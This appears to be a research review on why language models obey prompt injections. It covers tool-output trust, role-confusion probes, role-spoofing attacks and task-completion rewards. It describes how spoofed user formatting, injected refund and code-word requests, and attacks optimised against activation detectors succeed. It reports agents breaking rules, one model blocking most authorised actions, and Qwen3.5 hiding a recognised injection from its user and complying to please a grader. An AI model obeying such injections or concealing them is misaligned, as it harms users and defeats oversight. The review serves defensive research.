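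The prompted scores are better evidence, because there the model has been told that the user's text is only data. GPT-4's rise to 95.3% fits the view well, since it suggests that the model could already distinguish the two blocks and mostly lacked information about which one had authority. But GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage, since it helped write the tests, and it still carried out probes in the data in hundreds of cases. Phi-3-mini and Llama-3 received comparable prompts and still carried out at least half of the probes that they could answer. Telling those models whose instructions count was not enough, and they would have needed training to act on that information. The email client in Daniel's case also had clear rules, and it ran on a larger model in the Phi-3 family.

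### Scores for newer models

The *ASIDE* experiments come closer to testing what ordinary training teaches. Zverev and colleagues instruction-tuned base models, including Qwen 3 8B from 2025, on about 52,000 ordinary examples without any attacks. Special tokens marked the instructions and the data, and a system message explained which was which. The researchers also trained versions with a modified architecture, which scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher on separation than the conventional versions. The modified Qwen 3 8B scored 71.4%, so the conventional version probably scored between 27% and 59%. Consistent labels and a clear explanation therefore did not bring a conventional model close to full separation when the examples never required it to ignore an instruction.

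*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that before any defensive training, Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, followed 82.2% of SEP probes placed at the end of the data and 72.0% of those at the start. These are attack success rates, not separation scores. If the model could answer every probe when asked properly, 82.2% would correspond to a separation score of about 18%.

Peng and colleagues used a stricter test than the original for whether a model followed a probe. A witness can occur inside another word, or a model can quote the probe without answering it. They therefore counted a probe as followed only if the witness appeared and two other language models, asked three times each, agreed every time that the response followed it. A human check of 300 of the resulting labels found no errors.

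The test also avoids the problem with user messages, because the data arrived under a separate "input" role. But that role is unusual, and the untrained model may never have learned what it means. The result shows that a new label alone doesn't make a recent model treat text as mere data, but the model may treat tool outputs differently, because they have a familiar label and appear throughout its training.

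### What ordinary training teaches about tool outputs

Most training examples contain no injections, but they may still teach a model how much authority each role has. There are two opposing accounts of what they teach.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, argue that ordinary training data already teach models to rank sources of instructions. The data now consist largely of conversations with labelled roles, such as chat logs, records of agents at work and synthetic dialogues, in which the assistant nearly always does what the system message and the user ask. A model that learns this pattern will give weight to system and user text and not to tool text. They don't test the argument, and it has a gap. If tool outputs in the data rarely contain instructions, the model sees few examples of an assistant ignoring them, so the data don't settle what it should do when one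 appears.

Gros and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, found that text sometimes had more influence on a model when it was presented as coming from a tool. They asked seven models to judge untrusted answers, such as solutions to maths problems. OpenAI's published rules give tool messages "no authority", so Gros and Gleave expected that presenting the answer as the result of a made-up tool call would protect the judge. An automated attacker searched for text that would win a favourable verdict without solving the problem. In 29 of 60 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the tool result than without it. They succeeded less often in only one, and the other 30 showed no clear difference.

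The contrast was especially large for GPT-5.4 on the maths problems. When the system message warned the model not to trust the answer, attacks succeeded 2% of the time with the answer in the user's message and 63% with it in a tool result. Gros and Gleave suspect this is because the output of a search or a program is usually right in training, and often more reliable than the user or the model's own memory. The effect may be weaker in models that reason before answering. When Gros and Gleave replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with moderate reasoning switched on, the success rate with tool results fell from 97% to 27%. But the attacks had been developed against the model without reasoning, so new ones might succeed more often.

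### Believing a tool and obeying it

Many of the winning attacks in that study falsely claimed that someone had already checked the answer and found it correct, rather than instructing the judge. A model could learn to believe what tools report without learning to follow their instructions, so both accounts could be right. The study doesn't separate belief from obedience, because other attacks ordered the judge to give a particular verdict. Gros and Gleave make the related point that roles have to convey both where text comes from and how far to trust it.

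Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether models believe false tool outputs that contain no instructions. They let models solve arithmetic problems with a program that runs code, and secretly altered the numbers it returned. Across six models, 40.2% of final answers contained the wrong number, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. For false web search results, the rates were similar whether the content came from a tool (75.4%) or the user (77.4%). This fits the idea that models learn how reliable each tool is, since a program that does arithmetic is almost never wrong and a web page often is. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the models in the tool condition could run code.

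Syed and Yasaei (2026) ran the closest test of obedience in *Same Payload, Different Channel*. They wrote 98 malicious instructions and put each one, with the same wording, in different places in the input of ten open models. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments. Five of the models were "agent-native", meaning their developers advertise tool or agent use as a main aim of post-training.

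| Where the instruction appeared | Agent-native models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, with the same tools available | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| System message | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Tool descriptions or outputs | about 41% | about 42% |

These models give some sources more authority than others, so the strongest version of the view is wrong about them. But their ranking differs from the one developers intend, in which the system message outranks the user. The test doesn't include conflicting instructions from two sources, however, so a model might still follow the system message when it conflicts with the user.

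The bottom row combines instructions in tool descriptions with instructions in tool outputs. A tool's description tells the model what the tool does and how to use it. Instructions placed there succeeded 53.3% of the time on agent-native models and 46.0% on general ones, compared with 6.7% and 16.7% for instructions in tool outputs. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. But these rates come from different sets of cases, 50 for descriptions and 24 for outputs, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

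The comparison between tool outputs and user messages is cleaner because it uses the same 24 instructions in both. Moving them from the user's message to a tool output lowered compliance by 19.4 points in agent-native models and by 26.7 points in general ones. This result supports He and colleagues, at least for openly malicious commands.

It is less clear whether training on tools strengthens the effect. The agent-native models follow an instruction in a tool output about a quarter as often as one in a user's message, compared with almost two fifths as often for the general models. The agent-native models therefore show a larger relative drop, although their drop in percentage points is smaller. The groups also differ in many ways besides tool training, and some developers may have trained their models to resist injections.

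In *TrustMI* (2026), researchers built an adjustment to a model's internal activity that lowers its trust in users, then applied it to other parts of the input. On a standard test of agents with injections in tool outputs, applying it to both the tool outputs and the user's messages lowered the attack success rate in all six models, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Applying it to the user's messages alone did not help, and in Qwen3.5-9B the rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. The models therefore seem to have something like a level of trust for each source, which affects whether they act on an injection. But an agent that doubts a tool's facts might also ignore its instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the adjustment changed trust in the facts or in the instructions.

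### What would decide between the accounts

A single experiment could directly compare belief and obedience. Researchers would place either a false claim or an instruction in either the user's message or a tool output, using the same models and available tools throughout. If belief and obedience are separate, moving the text from the user's message to a reliable tool's output should make models more likely to believe the claim and less likely to follow the instruction. If a tool's reliability also gives it authority, models should become more likely to follow the instruction too. Yang and colleagues and Syed and Yasaei have each done roughly half of this experiment, but on different models and tasks.

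That would show how finished models behave, but not which training examples caused the behaviour. To find out, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same agent tasks, with no instructions in any tool output. The tools would always be right in the first copy's examples, while in the second copy's they would often be wrong and the assistant would check them. If the first copy then followed more embedded requests than the second, the reliability of tools in training would be a cause. A third copy, trained only on conversations between users and assistants, would show whether labelled roles are enough to teach a model to disregard instructions from tools, as He and colleagues suppose.

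An easier step would be to go through the public datasets that the Amazon team used for instruction tuning, count how often a tool output contains an instruction, and record what the assistant does next. If the assistant usually ignores such instructions, models trained on the data learn the ranking that He and colleagues describe. If it usually carries them out, as a coding agent should when the user points it to a to-do list, the models learn that tool outputs can contain instructions they should follow.

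## The view that models misjudge who is speaking

A model could learn the right ranking of sources and still follow instructions on a web page if it mistook them for the user's. Ye and colleagues argue that this happens, and they call the mistake *role confusion*. In their account, models have learned that users give instructions and tools supply information, but they identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds and much less by its role tag. So when a request inside a tool tag reads like something a user would type, the model treats it as an instruction from the user.

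The idea is hard to test from behaviour alone, because a model that mistakes the speaker and a model that identifies the speaker but ignores the ranking will both carry out the request. Ye and colleagues therefore examined *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

### Role probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Ordinary conversations would be poor training material for a probe of roles, because text in user tags also tends to consist of questions and requests. The probe might simply learn to spot questions. Ye and colleagues avoided this in three steps:

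1. They took 250 passages of web text that were not conversations and put a copy of each into every role they wanted to compare (system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool). The copies had identical words, so only the tags differed. Random filler text kept a passage's position from giving away its role.
2. They ran the copies through a model, collected the activations of the passage's tokens and trained a linear classifier to name the role. They left out the tag tokens themselves, so the probe could only learn how a tag changes the activations of the text inside it.
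3. They applied the probe to real conversations after removing or changing the tags.

For a token with activations $h$, the probe gives role $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})},$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights it has learned for that role. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its "userness" and its probability for the tool role its "toolness". They accepted a probe only if it also recognised the roles in real conversations with correct tags, which it had never seen in training.

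In one conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe gave gpt-oss-20b's reasoning an average score of 85% for the reasoning role. The score was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded just as strongly to text that only sounded like reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way.

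They then tested four models on 200 conversations from public datasets. To imitate an embedded request, they put the users' messages inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

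The tag had some effect, since userness fell in every model, but the text still registered mainly as the user's.

For the system role, position seems to matter more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% for the system role, while a correctly tagged system message that began at the 100th token scored about 5%.

These percentages measure the probe's confidence, and they don't rule out that the model represents the true role elsewhere. The tag tokens remain in the input, and later layers can attend to them when computing the output. The method also works only for roles that a linear classifier can tell apart. User and assistant text separated well in every model that Ye and colleagues tested, but the reasoning role often did not.

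### Role confusion and attack success

If role confusion causes injections to succeed, an injection with higher userness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b by placing the same command, to send out a secret file, in 212 different templates. Some attributed the command to the user, a tool or the assistant, some borrowed the formatting of other models, and some contained only irrelevant text. Across 1,000 attempts, they hid the command in one of ten Wikipedia articles, asked the agent to summarise the page and measured the userness of the command's own tokens. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

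Userness was still strongly linked to success in a regression that controlled for the claimed role. The control matters because the templates that presented text as a quote from the user might have worked better for some unrelated reason. A 10-percentage-point increase in userness multiplied the estimated odds of success by about 1.8.

So the probe's reading predicts compliance before the model starts writing, and the claimed role doesn't fully explain the link. But a third factor could still raise both userness and compliance. For example, a template that sets the command apart from the rest of the page might make it look more like a new message and also make it harder to overlook. Userness would then predict compliance even if the model never used it to decide whom to obey.

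Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a cause. They injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then rewrote it in ordinary prose with the same argument. The rewrite cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%. This experiment changed the style directly, though the rewrite could have changed other things too.

A more direct test would alter the activations and leave the text unchanged. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, did this for conflicts between the system message and the user, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe of the activations just before the model began to answer could predict which side it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict,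 its wording style and which side had asked for what reached 80%.

A linear probe also defines a direction in the space of activations, and adding that direction while the model writes should push it towards one side. On four of the conflicts, adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 13.2% to 15.6% of coherent responses. An average of four probes, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. A probe can therefore predict a model's behaviour very well even when adding its direction has little effect on that behaviour.

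None of these studies reports the equivalent test for userness. The adjustment in *TrustMI* lowered attack success rates, but it targeted trust, and a model could trust a text less while still attributing it to the same author.

### Whether models recognise injections and obey anyway

A simpler possible explanation than role confusion is that models notice an injection and follow it anyway. Experiments by Wen and colleagues appear to support this. They used the customer-service test described earlier, in which the user tries to override the system message.

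A probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer of Qwen3-4B. To find out which layers affected the outcome, the researchers used *activation patching*. They averaged the model's activations at the last token of the prompt over runs in which it resisted the attack. Then, in runs in which it complied, they replaced one layer's activations at that token with that layer's average and let the model continue. The *flip rate* is the share of these complying runs in which the model then resisted.

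Patching had little effect in the first 18 of the 36 layers. The flip rate then rose sharply and peaked at 91.7% in layer 24. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, so the patch wasn't simply breaking the model. In four other models the peak also came late, between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers. Wen and colleagues summarise this as the model having the relevant information in early layers and using it in later ones.

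Saying that a model "knows" about an attack in its first layer overstates what happens there. When the researchers disguised attacks by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, a detector at layer 1 caught 13.3% of them, and one at layer 24 caught all of them. The early layers apparently encode the vocabulary of an attack, which a classifier can use, but that is far from representing the fact that someone is trying to override the model's instructions.

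The late peak could also have another explanation. The patch changes only the last token, so after a patch in an early layer, later layers can copy the attack back from the unchanged activations of the other tokens. Early patches could therefore fail even if the model had already begun to settle on an answer. Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a point where an intervention works, and their tests suggest that earlier layers build up the signal.

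The test is also a poor match for the question of who is speaking, because the attack really did come from the user. A model could identify the speaker correctly and still break the developer's rules. Indirect injections are the relevant case, and the results for them were weak. For 150 successful injections in simulated search results, the flip rate peaked at 43.3% in the final layer, and a random change of the same size did equally well.

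Wen and colleagues blame the average they used, which was blurred by 300 different search topics. On a separate set of 44 successful indirect injections, they patched in activations from runs that had resisted *direct* attacks, and doing so at layer 24 flipped 95.5% of the outcomes. But those runs had ended in a polite refusal, so inserting their activations may make the model refuse whatever it has read. The result shows that researchers can stop compliance at that layer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles a document when nobody intervenes.

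The method failed with agents. In tests where Mistral-7B read tool outputs containing injections, a probe detected the injections perfectly from the first layer, but patching a single token never worked better than a random change. An agent writes many tokens before it acts, so there may be no single point at which to intervene.

A more direct test is to ask the model where the text came from. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, giving Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B tool outputs that contained text impersonating the user. The models attributed part of a tool output to a source other than the tool only when that part belonged to an injection that had succeeded. A model that recognised the injection and obeyed anyway should have named the tool as the source. The result therefore favours role confusion as the explanation for injections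 that impersonate the user.

However, a model's answer does not reliably reflect its internal state. When the injection also told the models how to answer questions about sources, Gemma nearly always gave the correct source and Qwen did so in three quarters of cases.

### Imitating the format of a conversation

Edelman and colleagues call this kind of attack *role spoofing*. It relies on the model following the ranking of sources but mistaking the attacker for the user.

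A model can, in principle, avoid misjudging who is speaking. The special tokens that mark the start of a message can't occur inside a tool output, because software breaks any typed imitation into ordinary tokens. The model only has to find the last of these special tokens and read the role next to it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can do this.

Current models nevertheless fail. The researchers wrote text that sounds like a user, added an imitation of the formatting around a user's message, and tried it in AgentDojo, a simulated office for testing agents against injections. Models refuse some harmful tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers also measured how often each model did the same tasks when the real user asked.

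| Model | Task done when the user asks | Task done when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

For four of the six models, an impostor in a tool output had nearly the same authority as the user. (The ratio above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error.) The test made the attack easier by passing injected text to the model without the usual escaping of characters such as quotation marks and line breaks. With AgentDojo's default escaping, the attack still reached 86.6% of the user's rate on GPT-5.4 but didn't work on Claude Opus 5. With a different output format, also escaped, it reached 83.6% of the user's rate on Claude Opus 5.

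Edelman and colleagues tested which cues mattered by showing models a conversation and asking whether a tool result contained a certain snippet. In one version, the snippet came from text that sounded like another role but had no false formatting. In the other, it came from random web prose, which gives no hint of its sender, placed inside false formatting. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the first kind but often wrong about the second, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on the first. The exact error rates depended on the question's wording.

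The newer results suggest that each model relies on its own mixture of cues, which complicates the claim that models go by how text sounds. Ye and colleagues had already found that position and stated roles matter as well as style.

### How training teaches the wrong cues

In ordinary training data, all these cues point to the same speaker. Text in user tags sounds like a user, follows the right formatting and appears in the expected place. A model that identifies the speaker by style therefore makes the same predictions as one that uses the tags, so training does not favor using the tags.

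Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, showed that even training meant to teach roles can go wrong in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy. They then tested it with system messages that contained a restriction, such as a ban on specific investment advice. Either the system message, which comes from the developer, or the user's message also contained a sentence lifting that restriction. A model that recognised roles should give the sentence more weight when it comes from the developer. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the developer. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training apparently taught the model to refuse whenever it saw such a sentence, which made it less sensitive to the source.

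To study the problem without any attacks in the training data, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. Each had a task in the system message and a user message that could be mistaken for a separate request. For example, if the task was to label a question as asking for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right response was "Hypothetical". After training, the model resisted 33% of the hijacking attempts in a public dataset, up from 4%.

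But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's responses hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data greatly reduced its reliance on this shortcut, and resistance to hijacking rose to 72%.

The new model used a different shortcut and treated the text nearest the start of the input as the instruction. Its accuracy on one type of attack was 100%, but fell below 50% when the researchers put a few general sentences before the main instruction. Changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token also made it less likely to follow the instruction, so distance from the start was at least part of the cause. This fits the later finding that gpt-oss-20b treats early text as the system's.

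Edelman and colleagues reproduced the same kind of substitution in a two-layer model, which they trained on artificial conversations in stages that imitate pretraining, instruction tuning and training against attacks. After instruction tuning, the model identified roles by content, so false formatting did not mislead it. After further training on messages whose content belonged to the wrong role, it ignored content and relied on formatting, even when the formatting was false. Attacks that combined misleading content with false formatting worked at both stages.

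They found similar results with Qwen3.5-27B, which they fine-tuned to answer questions about who sent a message. They trained one version on misleading content and the other on false formatting. The figures below are the share of correct answers on injections that neither version had seen in training.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on false formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
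| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False formatting, Qwen's own style | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False formatting, other styles | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version became perfect on the kind of attack it had trained on and gained little or nothing against the other. Training on both kinds might well fix both, but Edelman and colleagues expect that other cues would remain for attackers to exploit. The test also checks only the model's answers about sources, and a model that answers correctly might still act on an injection.

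### Remedies that don't rely on more examples

Wang and colleagues tried to make the true role easier to learn by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token gets position $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512. With the original 2,300 examples, the gap raised resistance to system-prompt extraction from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma-2-9B. It helped less against hijacking, where resistance rose from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma. On one set of attacks, Llama did slightly worse. Performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. A related approach gives data tokens separate embeddings.

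Edelman and colleagues' main remedy is to monitor the model for signs of confusion without changing it. The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can compare that record with a probe's reading and flag any part of a tool output that the probe classifies as something else. The researchers trained their probes on conversations made of random tokens, with no injections. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes caught more than 99% of the spoofing attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms on the clean test data. They also caught the injections that had led the models to answer wrongly about sources.

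Probes built in the style of Ye and colleagues did significantly worse at this, even after the researchers chose the best of more than 100 versions for each model. Those probes learn from single messages, while the newer ones learn from whole conversations. How confused a model appears therefore depends on how the probe was trained, which is a reason to treat the exact userness figures with caution.

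A detector that catches most attacks in a fixed set may catch fewer once attackers know about it. Wen and colleagues built a detector from the activations at layer 24, and it caught every plain injection at a false alarm rate of 5%. After they optimised the attack text to evade the detector, it caught 48%.

A role-spoofing detector also has nothing to detect when an embedded request doesn't impersonate anyone. Daniel's email, for example, came openly from a colleague. The model might still have mistaken his request for the user's, since it was a polite instruction like those users write, but these studies measured userness in chat messages and attacks, not in innocent requests inside emails. If the model correctly identified Daniel as the speaker and sent the confirmation anyway, role confusion can't explain why.

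## The view that rewards for finishing tasks make agents comply

The email assistant may have correctly identified Daniel as the source of the request and still sent the confirmation because that looked like part of dealing with his email. The fourth explanation attributes this kind of mistake to rewards for finishing tasks. The checkers in reinforcement learning score finished work, so an agent that stops or asks a question usually gets little reward. Real tasks also often require an agent to follow instructions in files or tool outputs, such as the steps in a project's setup guide. An agent that learns to do whatever seems to move the job forward may treat an embedded request as one more step.

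If rewards are the cause, changing what the checker rewards should change how often an agent complies, even if the agent reads the same text in training. The other three views don't predict this.

### When complying earns more

Suppose that an agent in training finds an instruction in a file and can't tell whether the task needs it. It can comply, ignore the instruction or ask the user. Four probabilities determine what each choice earns:

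- $p$ is the chance that the agent gets the rest of the task right.
- $q$ is the chance that the task needs the instruction.
- $d$ is the chance that following an unneeded instruction makes the task fail the check.
- $a$ is the chance that a question gets a useful answer before the attempt ends.

The checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Assume also that skipping a needed instruction always fails the task, and that a useful answer always leads to the right choice. The expected rewards are then

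$$R_{\text{comply}} = p\,[1-(1-q)d], \qquad R_{\text{ignore}} = p\,(1-q), \qquad R_{\text{ask}} = p\,a.$$

Complying beats ignoring when $q > (1-q)d$, and it beats asking when $1-(1-q)d > a$. The table uses invented numbers, with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$ throughout.

| Situation | Comply | Ignore | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra actions rarely matter ($d = 0.05$, $a = 0.5$) | 0.764 | 0.720 | 0.400 |
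| The checker often penalises extra actions ($d = 0.5$, $a = 0.5$) | 0.440 | 0.720 | 0.400 |
| Questions nearly always get answers ($d = 0.05$, $a = 0.98$) | 0.764 | 0.720 | 0.784 |
| Complying means abandoning the task ($d = 1$, $a = 0.5$) | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.400 |

In the first row, complying earns the highest reward even though nine in ten of the instructions are unnecessary. An agent that could tell which instructions are necessary would earn 0.8, only 0.036 more than one that obeys them all, so this kind of training does little to reward learning the difference.

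The result depends heavily on $d$, and real checkers vary. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how several benchmarks score agents. GAIA checks only the final answer, so an agent could email a stranger along the way without lowering its score. The database tasks in AgentBench compare the final state of the table with the correct one, so an agent that made an unnecessary change to the table would fail. In the Amazon team's tool-use training, the effect of an extra action on the reward would depend on whether each task's success criteria rule out changes that the user didn't ask for.

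### The argument for a compliance bias

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian define *compliance bias* as an agent's incentive to proceed when it lacks the information or permission to do so safely. They argue that it begins in training and that benchmarks and product measures then reinforce it.

Companies track how many tasks an agent completes and how many turns it takes. An agent that asks questions scores worse on both, even if every question was justified.

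They note that, on benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. Some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. But one of their examples shows that flawed graders can reward doing nothing as well as doing too much. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, higher than GPT-4o.

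The claim about training has the least direct support. It relies on research into *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a truthful one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian infer that the same reward signal teaches agents to proceed with tasks when they shouldn't. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy as "mostly observational" and says this evidence doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes.

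Preference training may strengthen sycophancy, but a sycophantic model tries to please its user, and an injection usually asks for something the user would object to. Sycophancy could explain why a model is reluctant to interrupt the user with a question, but not why it would follow a stranger's instructions against the user's wishes.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence on whether training makes models less likely to ask questions. They had models write the next message in conversations between people, such as a supporter and someone seeking emotional support. They concluded that instruction tuning didn't increase the use of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and that preference training reduced it. The figures for one pair of Mistral models are less clear. In the emotional support conversations,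 follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages after preference training, but the margins of error overlapped. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarifying questions stayed below 1%.

Agents still seldom ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. When the task was to find information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Rewards for finishing tasks may not be the reason, because asking often didn't help. Only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and for five of nine models, runs in which the agent asked a question went worse than runs of the same task in which it didn't.

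But rewards can change this habit. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading agents passed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4 to 24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for asking about the right things without asking too much. The model got better at asking and at completing the tasks, including in areas where it hadn't trained. This is good evidence that a model's willingness to stop depends partly on what training rewards, but the benchmark contains no injections.

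Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also tested seven models in simulated personnel and server-administration tasks. The agent should have paused in 120 scenarios because it lacked some information, confirmation or permission, and it had everything it needed in 24. Llama 3.1 8B fitted their account well, because it paused in only 50.8% of the scenarios where it should have and completed 91.7% of those where it had what it needed. Claude Opus 4.6 paused in 61.7% of the scenarios where it should have but completed only 29.2% of the others, so it refused most actions that the user had clearly authorised.

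They describe these results as two opposite forms of compliance bias. The term fits poorly, since a bias towards proceeding should not produce an agent that blocks seven in ten authorised actions. A more natural reading is that developers train their models differently, and that some of this training outweighs any pressure to finish tasks.

### Agents that put completion before caution

Several studies have found that agents continue with a task when they have reason to stop. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine computer-use models 90 tasks that were unsafe, infeasible or ambiguous in context, and the models pursued the goal anyway in 80.8% of cases on average. The models often focused on how to act rather than whether to act. They also justified actions on the grounds that the user had requested them, a justification that doesn't apply to requests embedded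 in data.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The developer's instructions included a regulation requiring certified suppliers for large purchases and a request to keep costs down. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Depending on the model, the assistant chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule when it was written as a plain requirement, but only 34% of the time when the instructions added that inspections were unlikely and the fine was small.

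If training on tasks caused these failures, the models that developers describe as trained mainly for agent work should have broken the rule more often than the chat assistants did. Okamoto and colleagues found no such pattern. However, the developers' descriptions are a crude measure of training, and the rule-breaking served the user rather than a third party.

Studies that compare a model before and after training give better evidence about the cause. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on harmless demonstrations of web tasks and then gave them harmful tasks.

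| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

The models probably completed more harmful tasks after training partly because they became more skilled, since all three also completed more ordinary tasks. Qwen2.5-7B completed four times as many harmful tasks after training, although it also refused more often. Greater skill can't explain why Llama refused less often, so training also made that model less cautious. However, the models learned by copying demonstrations and received no reward for finishing tasks.

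Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer questions with a search tool, rewarding correct final answers in the right format. The trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But when a short prompt made them search before they could refuse, their search queries were much more harmful than those of the original models, with safety scores up to 68.6% lower for Qwen. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favours queries closely matching the request. Adding a penalty for moving towards harmful queries restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy.

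Agents' behavior can also change without any training. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that giving agents expert-written guides to ordinary procedures raised their accuracy on harmless tasks by 8.7 percentage points and their rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 12.7 points. In all three studies, the harmful request was the task itself. The studies show that agents can become less cautious as they get better at finishing tasks, but not that this improvement makes them more willing to follow instructions found in a document.

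### Requests that fit alongside the user's task

The worked example predicts that agents will follow additive requests, which they can satisfy while completing the user's task, much more often than requests that require abandoning it. An informal experiment from 2026 compared the two kinds of request on sixteen large models. It exists only as a preliminary write-up, which an online forum automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text, so its figures warrant more caution than those from the papers above.

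The experimenter added a sentence to the end of a tool's result, such as a weather report. One version asked the model to include a code word in its answer, and this worked in 85 of 96 attempts (88.5%). Another asked it to reply with only the code word, and this worked in 33 of 96 (34.4%). A more forceful version of the second request worked in 37 of 96 (38.5%), so the forceful tone made little difference.

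The experimenter attributes the 54-point gap to what each request demanded, but the requests also differed in other ways. The additive one was worded as a note from the system, while the other openly told the model to ignore the user's question, which is a familiar sign of an attack. The scoring also favoured the additive request, because an attempt counted as a success if the code word appeared and the model didn't flag it.

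A second test kept the action the same and changed only the wording. The models acted as support agents who could issue refunds, and a customer's ticket contained a planted request for a $500 refund. A model could issue the refund and still deal with the ticket, so every version was additive. Phrased as a polite aside, the request succeeded once in 48 attempts. It succeeded 24 times as a calm system note and 9 times when it announced that it was overriding the refund policy. An additive request can therefore fail almost completely if the wording is wrong. (These figures add up to 34 refunds, but the write-up's counts for individual models add up to only 31.)

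The experimenter also read the models' reasoning and concluded that some recognised the injection and complied because they thought a grader wanted them to. The main evidence comes from the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which identified the text as an injection in 62 of 86 trials, never told the user, and complied in 39. It must therefore have both recognised the injection and complied in at least 15 trials. Some of its reasoning included the claim that giving the weather would fail the evaluation and giving the code word would pass.

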